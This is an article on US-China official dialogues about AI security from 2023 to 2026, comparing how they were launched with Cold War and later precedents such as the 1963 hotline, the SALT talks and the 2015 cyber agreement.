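# Bilateral government talks on AI security and the timing of their launch

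## What a bilateral AI security dialogue is and how one is set up

Officials from the United States and China, the two countries that lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the technology's dangers. The two governments did not hold another official meeting on AI until 20 September 2026, though both had seemed willing to continue. In August 2024, China's account of a meeting between senior officials pointed to a second round, as the newsletter Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, but that round never took place.

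The Geneva meeting was an official, or "track 1", dialogue, in which serving officials from both sides spoke for their governments. An AI security dialogue is an official dialogue about protection against serious harm from AI. Unofficial, or "track 2", dialogue brings together scholars, former officials and technical experts who cannot commit their governments, and "track 1.5" mixes them with serving officials. An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn or question the other about an AI-related event. It may come out of a dialogue, but governments need it at short notice between meetings. A memorandum between agencies is narrower still and sets out how two ministries or armed forces will deal with each other on one subject. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Their militaries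 separately promised a memorandum on crisis communication, according to the list of results published by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

By contrast, in a negotiation meant to end in binding limits, each side gives something up because the other does. Some Americans want the AI talks to lead to such limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think this asks too much. They want officials to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, and to take up red lines only once some trust exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, calls this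 approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own security, whatever the other does.

MacCarthy and Schonander give the example of the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his policy depend on the other's, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. But if each government would have taken a step anyway, it is hard to show that the talks achieved anything. A dialogue of this sort can more plausibly add a confidence-building measure, such as notification or exchange of information, that lowers the risk that one side will misread the other without limiting what either may build.

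### The subject, and the word *anquan*

AI security includes misuse by criminals or terrorists, cyberattack, loss of human control and military accidents. Governments and experts define its scope differently. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with AI that helps hackers, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and unreliable output that could wreck critical infrastructure. A Chinese expert cited in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, also wants a limited agenda, but hers includes fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems and red lines for AI in nuclear command. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader still. Its second version, from September 2025, covers catastrophic risks, open-source models (which anyone can download and alter) and effects on employment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

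Translation adds to the confusion, because Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) gives engineers a rough distinction in which safety concerns harm the system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. Britain signalled a turn towards national security and crime in February 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* in both names. Translation from Chinese into English can split the one word into two. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "AI safety risks" in one sentence and "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security" in another, where the Chinese text uses *anquan* for both.

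Chinese officials also use the word for things that few Americans would consider part of AI safety. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" and *anquan* in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Their score compares how often two words occur within 15 words of each other with what chance would produce (0 is chance, 1 means the words always go together). In the American texts, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, "stability" was closest to *anquan* (0.24), but "evaluation/testing" was nearly as close (0.23), so there is some common ground. These were mostly domestic rules and strategies, and diplomats may use the word more narrowly. Still, the Cyberspace Administration, which has led on AI standards in China, also controls online information,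 as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out. The American delegation could therefore take an agenda item on "AI *anquan*" to mean tests for dangerous capabilities, while the Chinese delegation takes it to include control of political content.

### From soundings to a standing body

Talks between governments often begin as talks among people outside government, known as track 2. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI in national security. David Edelman, a participant and former US official, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings explore ideas, not policies, and leave governments "total deniability". Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* says the two teams decided to write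 parallel glossaries so that each would know what the other meant. At a meeting in Munich in February 2024 they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes how they compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published, without seeking a shared one. A year later they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Tsinghua CISS calls track 2 a supplementary channel that can "eventually support official talks". The Brookings–Tsinghua meetings had been going for about four years before the two presidents first agreed to official ones.

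Once the two leaders agree to hold a dialogue, their officials have an instruction to set it up. Biden and Xi agreed to one on 15 November 2023 at an estate south of San Francisco, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), and Trump and Xi did so in Beijing in May 2026. Officials have less to go on when only one government has put the agreement in writing. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the 2026 agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but the White House at first announced nothing formally. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* had to piece together the American position from television interviews, in one of which Trump said that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing.

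Next, each government has to decide who will lead, and talks can stall at this step even if no one objects to them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides, in which the people who know how to test frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are not the people with the power to make decisions. In Washington, the main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department and cannot regulate. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, although several of its members do. A US official looking for a counterpart may find a ministry with no technical staff, or a laboratory that has the staff but no authority.

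The Geneva talks illustrate the difficulty, though analysts disagree about how. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China. MacCarthy and Schonander describe American technical experts facing Chinese political officials. Asia Society finds generalists on both sides, and argues that this is the main reason the channel did not outlast the change of US administration. In 2026 the Treasury took over the American lead because the dialogue had grown out of trade negotiations run by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September meeting in New York within economic and trade consultations. The Treasury's lead gave the talks a minister close to the president, but also exposed them to trade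 disputes. In July 2026 a person familiar with the trade channel warned that China's "continued escalations will have consequences", according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

The next step is to agree on an agenda, and talks suffer when governments skip it. Ryan Hass, a former US official who once prepared a state visit by Xi, calls the 2024 attempt "shambolic" in his conversation with Edelman because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what they would discuss and achieve. Deciding what to leave out is as hard as deciding what to include. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can judge a model's safety without access to it, and in Washington that can sound like an attempt to get American technology. The Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina says that her country would not accept "being folded passively" into review procedures defined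 by the United States alone. Yet Tsinghua CISS complained that Beijing had published no clear agenda of its own for the renewed talks, which left Americans to propose many of the items.

US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, complicate the talks. Developers need large numbers of these chips to build frontier models, so the controls hold back China's development of the technology under discussion. Chinese officials objected to the controls in Geneva, but the New York talks left the subject out, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The worry is linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on concessions on another. For instance, China might restrain its open-source models in return for better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such trade, as does McGuire, who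 wants the controls tightened. Rejecting it is easier for Americans than for Chinese officials, whose country is subject to the controls.

Once the two governments have an agenda, they still have to set a date. After their November 2023 agreement, China and the United States did not agree to hold the first round until Foreign Minister Wang Yi and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met in Bangkok in January 2024, according to *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (Sun and Liu, 2024). They never set a date for the round that China announced in August 2024.

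After a meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout. In the Geneva readouts, both governments called the talks "constructive", but the US raised misuse of AI, including by China, and China protested against US restrictions. They issued no joint statement. The two governments' wording differed again in September 2026 (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November". (Super intelligence has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since 2026. It does not mean an AI that surpasses all humans.) The White House said both countries had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,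 2026), but the Chinese text kept the old one. These differences are minor. A phrase that both governments use but understand differently can do more harm, because each may later hold the other to a meaning it never accepted. Liu found this problem in the readouts of the May 2026 summit, where both sides claimed "stability" but meant different things by it (*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*).

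Finally, a standing body keeps talks going when leaders turn to other business. Asia Society warns that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to follow through. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a body through which the two governments would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would sit above subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues have lasted when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides saw some use in attending.

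### Summits and deliverables

Leaders who meet want something to announce, called a deliverable, and a summit date gives officials a deadline for producing it. In Hass's reading of the May 2026 agreement, Trump and Xi knew they would meet again in September, so announcing talks committed their staffs to showing some progress by then. Xinhua's September list of eight "deliverables and understandings" includes the pursuit of drug traffickers, two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, and, in seventh place, the AI dialogue.

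The summit deadline seems to have produced a quick result. A summit can also lead governments to announce an arrangement before they have agreed on what it is. In New York on Sunday 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents, and a day later Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By Friday night the White House had announced an incident channel. Officials may have worked on it privately beforehand, but Berkowitz noted that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

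### Three dates for one launch

"Launch" can refer to the leaders' agreement to talk, the first meeting, or the creation of a standing body, and the US-China record differs depending on which meaning is used.

| Event | First dialogue | Second dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' agreement to talk | 15 November 2023 | 14 May 2026 (opening of the Beijing summit) |
| First meeting | 14 May 2024 | 20 September 2026 |
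| Creation of a standing body | never | 25 September 2026 |
| Launch lag | 181 days | 129 days |

The launch lag is the number of days from the leaders' agreement to the first meeting. It excludes the years of unofficial exploratory talks beforehand and doesn't show whether a second meeting followed. It also depends on what counts as a meeting. The September announcements referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York session was the first. Yet in November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described a "new" dialogue, to take place in Shenzhen. If the New York session counts only as an item in trade talks, the lag runs to Shenzhen and is about six months, no shorter than the first.

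## Earlier channels between rival powers, 1963 to 2024: nuclear, military and cyber

Both US-China dialogues on AI held their first meeting within about six months of the leaders' agreement. Earlier channels between rival powers took between eight weeks and two years to open, and some closed within months. The US-Soviet cases are better documented because archives have released letters, telegrams and minutes. For the US-China cases, historians still depend mostly on official announcements and participants' recollections.

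### The hotline between Washington and Moscow

The idea of a direct line between the American and Soviet leaders is usually credited to the Cuban missile crisis, but it is older. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, suggested it to American officials in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, both expressed interest in 1960. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962, and Soviet diplomats put forward a draft treaty covering the link in June. The negotiations then stalled, and there was still no direct line when the crisis began that October.

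Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other through their embassies instead. At 4:43 p.m. on 26 October 1962, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a letter in which Khrushchev offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. The embassy had to translate it, and its cable, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m. The State Department's edition of the letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records that the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about twelve hours after the messenger delivered it.

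During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a diplomatic letter could take up to 24 hours to arrive, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday*. By the morning after he sent his first offer, Khrushchev saw that the United States had not invaded Cuba and decided to ask for more. He released a new message only hours after Kennedy and his advisers had received the first, so they had to work out which offer still stood.

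The negotiations moved quickly after the crisis. The United States presented its proposal in December 1962, and the two governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader measures would follow. The line went into service on 30 August, 71 days after the signing.

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teletype, which prints text at a distance, instead of a telephone. Officials feared that two leaders talking under pressure might decide hastily, lose their tempers or suffer from a bad translation, and text gave the reader time to think. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), available online from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the terms. Moscow sent messages in Russian and Washington in English, so each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters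 for its own alphabet. The United States also sold the Soviet Union encoding machines. Each side prepared the key tapes for its own outgoing messages and passed copies to the other through the embassies, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* notes that the main circuit was a transatlantic cable, with a radio circuit in reserve.

The memorandum reserves the line for use "in time of emergency" but does not define an emergency, a gap that the 2026 AI incident channel shares. The memorandum does require each government to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The two sides settled the engineering in detail but left their leaders to judge when to use the line.

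The crisis that led to the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours had been building since 12 May 1967, when the Soviet leadership gave Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. The United States and the Soviet Union did not use their hotline in the crisis until 5 June, hours after the fighting had started, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Lyndon Johnson. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive message since the line opened. By 10 June the two governments had sent 20 messages.

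Simon and Simon examined each of these messages and found that the line had served very different purposes. They think Soviet officials may have drafted the opening message before the war. It was vague, lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the machine shortly beforehand and asked how it worked. On this reading, he was buying time for his allies, though Simon and Simon concede that Moscow may simply have been slow to learn what was happening.

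The exchange on 6 June was sincere but badly timed. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, had settled its position overnight, but Kosygin's message didn't go out until about ten hours later. The real bargaining was happening at the United Nations in New York, where the Soviet ambassador was waiting for instructions that travelled more slowly than hotline messages. A deputy foreign minister eventually rang him on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. By the time Kosygin wrote to Johnson that he accepted the ceasefire text, Johnson's own diplomats had already told him.

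Two other exchanges were more useful. Johnson complained to Kosygin that Soviet newspapers were accusing American aircraft of taking part in the war, and said Kosygin knew perfectly well where the American carriers were. American diplomats had made the same complaint with little effect. This time the Soviet authorities asked their own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so the Americans kept rebutting the charge. Two days later Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that US planes were flying to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin, who had not known of the attack, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

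On 10 June, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the line to warn that the Soviet Union would take steps "including military" unless Israel stopped. Johnson made no threat in return. He replied that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus, and the danger passed after six messages in little more than three hours. A Soviet intelligence officer in Washington had instructions to find out over lunch how the Americans would react to an intervention, but the lunch took place too late to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor place to negotiate, partly because it is faster than the contacts from which leaders learn what the other side is thinking.

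Two weeks later, Johnson told Kosygin that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". The record best supports this claim for the messages that gave the other side a fact it lacked, such as why American planes were in the air. Those messages were also the closest to the hotline's original purpose.

The hotline has outlasted the Soviet Union. The leaders did not use it in another crisis for four years, but the operators tested it every hour. A former operator recalled in eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool between US and Moscow* that the Pentagon often sent baseball scores and the Kremlin preferred passages from Russian literature. Satellites replaced the telegraph cables under a 1971 agreement, and a 1984 upgrade added images.

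### Strategic arms talks and the year they lost

In 1966 the Soviet Union began building a missile defence system around Moscow, and Johnson feared a race in defences as well as in weapons. In January 1967 he proposed talks on both. Kosygin agreed in principle within five weeks, but the talks did not begin, as Kieninger (2016) describes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. When the two men met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up strategic arms.

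According to Kieninger, Soviet leaders delayed the talks because their country was behind and they wanted to catch up before negotiating. The State Department's Office of the Historian says they held the talks back by tying them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. Both accounts may be true, since a government that prefers to wait has reason to set conditions.

In June 1968 Kosygin finally agreed to the talks. He and Johnson announced them in parallel statements on 1 July, the day their governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In mid-August the Politburo approved a letter proposing that delegations begin work in Geneva on 30 September and that both governments announce the date around 22 August (*Text of letter from Chairman of the USSR Council of Ministers A. N. Kosygin to the President of the USA*, 1968). The White House planned to announce a summit as well, on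 21 August.

On 20 August Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, where a reforming Communist government had been loosening the Party's control. Kosygin sent his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to tell Johnson in person instead of using the hotline. A record of the meeting released by the CIA (1968) shows Dobrynin reading the message aloud. The White House shelved its announcement. Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, had warned in July that the Soviet Union might intervene and that Johnson shouldn't hurry to meet Kosygin.

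The invasion explains only part of the delay. Within weeks Johnson was asking about a summit again, and the Soviet leaders responded warmly. Some of Johnson's advisers objected that a meeting would look like forgiveness. Richard Nixon won the election in November and let Moscow know that he opposed any summit before he took office. Clifford guessed that a new administration might need a year to get back to the same point, and he was almost exactly right. Nixon's staff worked out a new negotiating position, while Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tried to trade the opening of the talks for Soviet help over Vietnam. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, says in an interview at the National Security Archive that this did not work because Moscow had less influence over North Vietnam than Nixon and Kissinger supposed.

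The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, according to TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation*. That was 504 days after the announcement and nearly 14 months after the date Kosygin had proposed.

Historians disagree about how much was lost in those months, and most of the argument concerns multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). These allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Land-based missiles with MIRVs make a first strike more tempting because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's in their silos, and a side that waits may lose the force it was relying on.

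Arms control also faced a deadline, because a ban on MIRVs was much easier to check before testing had finished than afterwards. The United States could watch for test flights from a distance, but once a missile was in its silo nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it held. The United States carried out its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. When the talks were fully under way in early 1970, it had MIRVs ready to deploy and the Soviet Union had not tested any. Garthoff says a ban at that point would have suited the Americans better, since they could have deployed the weapon at once if the agreement collapsed.

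Garthoff thinks the lost year ended an already slim chance of banning MIRVs. According to Kieninger, Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, believed that a serious agreement needed a ban, but they left it out of the American opening position because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, would have opposed it. The delegation was instructed to refer any Soviet proposal for a ban to Washington. Garthoff goes further and argues that Johnson and Rusk would have proposed one themselves. Nixon's negotiators proposed a ban in the spring of 1970, but they added a demand for on-site inspection that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. Former Soviet negotiators have since told Garthoff that their government had not decided on a ban, and he concludes that nobody will ever know whether it would have agreed to one.

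Others think that the date made little difference because both governments wanted MIRVs. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, makes this case in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world". Krepon considers the regret insincere, since everyone involved had known what would follow. He also quotes William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, who called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of the first round of talks but doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban through the Pentagon. The essays in *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason 2016) are similarly divided. Two American scholars argue that the US government saw restraint as a danger to its security and alliances, while two Russian scholars think that early limits would have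 made the rivalry far less intense.

Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, called it a myth that 1970 was the last chance and thought a ban on land-based MIRVs might still be practical. He also doubted that MIRVs had made war much more likely. By 1975 submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, carried 31 percent of each side's strategic launchers, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation.

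Without the delay, the talks would probably have had only a small chance of producing a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. Johnson would have had to overrule his generals, the Soviet leaders would have had to give up a weapon they had not yet tested, and the two sides would have had to agree before the United States began deployment in mid-1970. The actual talks took two and a half years to produce their first agreements, in May 1972. The buildup that followed without a ban was large. The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, and the superpowers' arsenals grew past 10,000 warheads.

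The talks themselves survived and led to a treaty limiting missile defences and to a temporary cap on missile launchers. The leaders signed a second agreement in 1979, but it ran into the same trouble as the 1968 announcement when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never voted on it.

### Military lines between Washington and Beijing

In 1998 China and the United States set up two channels that should have helped in an emergency: a direct telephone link between the presidents, and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on safety at sea, which is Godek and Elmgren's model for an AI body. The telephone link failed its first serious test in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about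 a week.

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield with 24 people on board. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. His embassy rang the foreign and defence ministries but could not get an answer. He met an assistant foreign minister about 12 hours after the collision. China held the crew for 11 days, until Prueher signed a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

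American officials usually attribute China's silence to how it makes decisions. They say that no officer or diplomat wants to answer the telephone before the Party leadership has settled on a position, and that in 2001 the leadership needed time to find out what its own armed forces had done. Chinese officers have said they are also wary of rules and hotlines because these make it safer for American aircraft to spy along China's coast, and China wants those flights to stop.

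This may be why the collision, unlike the Cuban crisis, did not quickly lead to a better communications link. The two armed forces discussed the accident under their maritime agreement in September 2001, but their defence ministries did not sign an agreement for their own telephone link until February 2008. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, made the first call that April, seven years after the collision.

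China deliberately began the next long interruption after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. On 5 August its Foreign Ministry announced eight countermeasures, which cancelled calls between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and migration. The telephone link between the defence ministries still existed, but when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his counterpart. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait while both countries' defence ministers were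 attending a conference in Singapore. The ministers had shaken hands at dinner, but the Chinese minister had refused a meeting because he was under American sanctions.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping restored the military contacts on 15 November 2023, at the summit where they also agreed to hold talks on AI. The two countries' top officers spoke by video on 21 December, and the defence policy talks resumed in Washington on 8 January 2024, 54 days after the summit. The maritime safety meetings resumed in April, and the theatre commanders spoke in September. Officials could move fast because these meetings already had known members and agendas. The AI talks had neither, and took more than three times as long to begin as the defence policy talks took to resume.

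China and the United States also tried to start talks on nuclear weapons. After Biden and Xi met by video on 15 November 2021, the White House reported that they had agreed to look at starting talks on strategic stability. Officials met nearly two years later, in Washington on 6 November 2023. By then the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. The United States wanted to know what the build-up was for. China has long replied that the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger, should reduce theirs first, a position somewhat like that of the Soviet leaders in 1967. The Americans got few answers at the meeting. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it was suspending discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan.

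The United States has also withdrawn contact. It suspended military exchanges with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and restricted them again after the 2001 collision. More recently, American officials have argued that military channels should stay open precisely when relations are bad. Chinese officials have tended to see open channels as a benefit of good relations, so cutting them is an obvious way to show anger over Taiwan.

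### Commercial hacking and the 2015 agreement

Cyber talks are the closest precedent for AI talks in subject matter, since both deal with software that governments can copy, hide and deny using. Talks between the United States and China began after a public accusation in February 2013, when Mandiant, an American security firm, published a report tracing years of theft from companies to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. China denied it. On 13 April, during a visit to Beijing, Secretary of State John Kerry announced that the two governments would set up a working group on cyber issues.

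It held its first meeting in Washington 86 days later, on 8 July 2013, at a bad time for the Americans. In June Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had begun revealing the scale of American electronic surveillance, including operations against Chinese targets. US officials wanted to distinguish espionage for national security, which they regarded as something all states do, from the theft of trade secrets to help companies, which they considered illegitimate. Snowden's disclosures made it easier for Chinese officials to present their country as the victim and to reject the distinction as self-serving.

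On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department made public an indictment of five Chinese army officers for hacking American firms, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. China suspended the two countries' cyber working group the same day. The group had existed for ten months and produced no known change in Chinese behaviour. The indictment had no real chance of bringing the officers to trial, but it showed that the United States could identify individual hackers and was willing to name them.

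The threat of sanctions shortly before a state visit brought China back to the talks. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from hacking. At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi was due in Washington for his first state visit, *The Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. In early September Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's head of security, to Washington with a large delegation, and the two sides negotiated for several days. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for requests that had gone unanswered. The dialogue first met on 1 December, 67 days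 after the announcement.

The promise did not forbid ordinary espionage, including thefts like one the United States had discovered earlier that year. Hackers whom officials linked to China had stolen the personnel records of more than 20 million people from a government agency.

Commercial hacking did fall. *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by FireEye, another American security firm, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The number of active intrusions FireEye could see dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The cause is disputed. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi announced their agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it.

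The decline began around the time of the indictments, which fits the view that exposure and the threat of punishment worked. It also coincided with changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption, and both campaigns made it harder for officers to hack companies on the side. Part of the decline may also have been only apparent, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and it thought the remaining groups had become more selective and better at hiding. CrowdStrike, a competitor, reported in October 2015 that hackers it connected with the Chinese government had tried to enter seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the agreement, the first of them the day after it was reached.

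The improvement did not last. By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, and that December the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, this time with ties to the civilian intelligence service. The deal may have prolonged a decline in hacking that had other causes, and it gave American officials a standard that China had publicly accepted. The measured decline is weak evidence that talks reduced the hacking. The working group had talked for ten months without result, and the two governments reached the agreement only when Xi wanted to protect his state visit.

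### Starting and surviving

The table gives dates for the channels whose exact starting day is known. For the hotline, the first date is when the agreement was signed and the second is when the line entered service.

| Channel | Agreement | First meeting or service | Days between | What interrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | 20 June 1963 | 30 August 1963 | 71 | Nothing lasting |
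| Strategic arms talks | 1 July 1968 | 17 November 1969 | 504 | Invasion and change of president, before the start |
| US-China cyber working group | 13 April 2013 | 8 July 2013 | 86 | Indictments, May 2014 |
| US-China cybercrime dialogue | 25 September 2015 | 1 December 2015 | 67 | Replaced in 2017, after a change of president |
| US-China nuclear arms talks | 15 November 2021 (American account) | 6 November 2023 | 721 | Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 |
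| US-China defence policy talks (restored) | 15 November 2023 | 8 January 2024 | 54 | No break by the end of 2024 |

Crises helped start some of these channels, but only where both governments already wanted roughly the same thing. The Cuban crisis revived a proposal that Washington and Moscow had each already put in writing. After the Hainan collision, the defence telephone link took seven years to set up, as China had doubts about making American patrols safer. Summits led to new channels more reliably, because in both 2015 and 2023 officials needed something to show by a fixed date. Nuclear arms talks were the slowest to start, because the weaker side was still building up its arsenal and had reason to delay.

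Talks that had been agreed on could also fall through before they began. In August 1968 the strategic arms talks had a place, a date and a draft announcement, but the plans collapsed overnight. An election then extended the delay from perhaps a few months to more than a year. Any dialogue that leaders agree on late in a presidential term faces a similar risk.

The hotline was easier to maintain than the other channels because it had no agenda, required no travel and put neither side in a position to make concessions. Operators could keep it working through the worst years of the Cold War without any minister having to defend the decision. A scheduled meeting between officials is much more visible, so cancelling one is a more effective protest. China cancelled or suspended such meetings in 2014, 2022 and 2024, twice over Taiwan, which was unrelated to the subject of the talks.

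Even so, a working line may still go unused. Washington and Moscow did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 war, and China did not take Austin's call about the balloon, though both lines were working. When China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, the two governments had held only one meeting of the AI dialogue, two months earlier.

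## The first US-China dialogue on AI, from unofficial talks to January 2025

Unofficial talks preceded the May 2024 meeting by several years. In July 2019 Tsinghua University held a session on AI governance at its annual World Peace Forum in Beijing. Researchers from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's CISS, whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, recalled this in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. The first round took place that October. By January 2025 the two teams had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video.

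### What the unofficial talks did

Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks for Brookings, worried that in an AI arms race, each side might think the other didn't understand how AI systems fail. Each would then expect the other to rush unsafe weapons into service, and would have a reason to cut corners itself. Before the early rounds, each team therefore wrote memos for the other about how it thought AI could fail. Meserole considers these memos among the most useful things the teams produced. People who wanted to field military AI quickly could no longer argue that the other country didn't understand the dangers and would ignore them.

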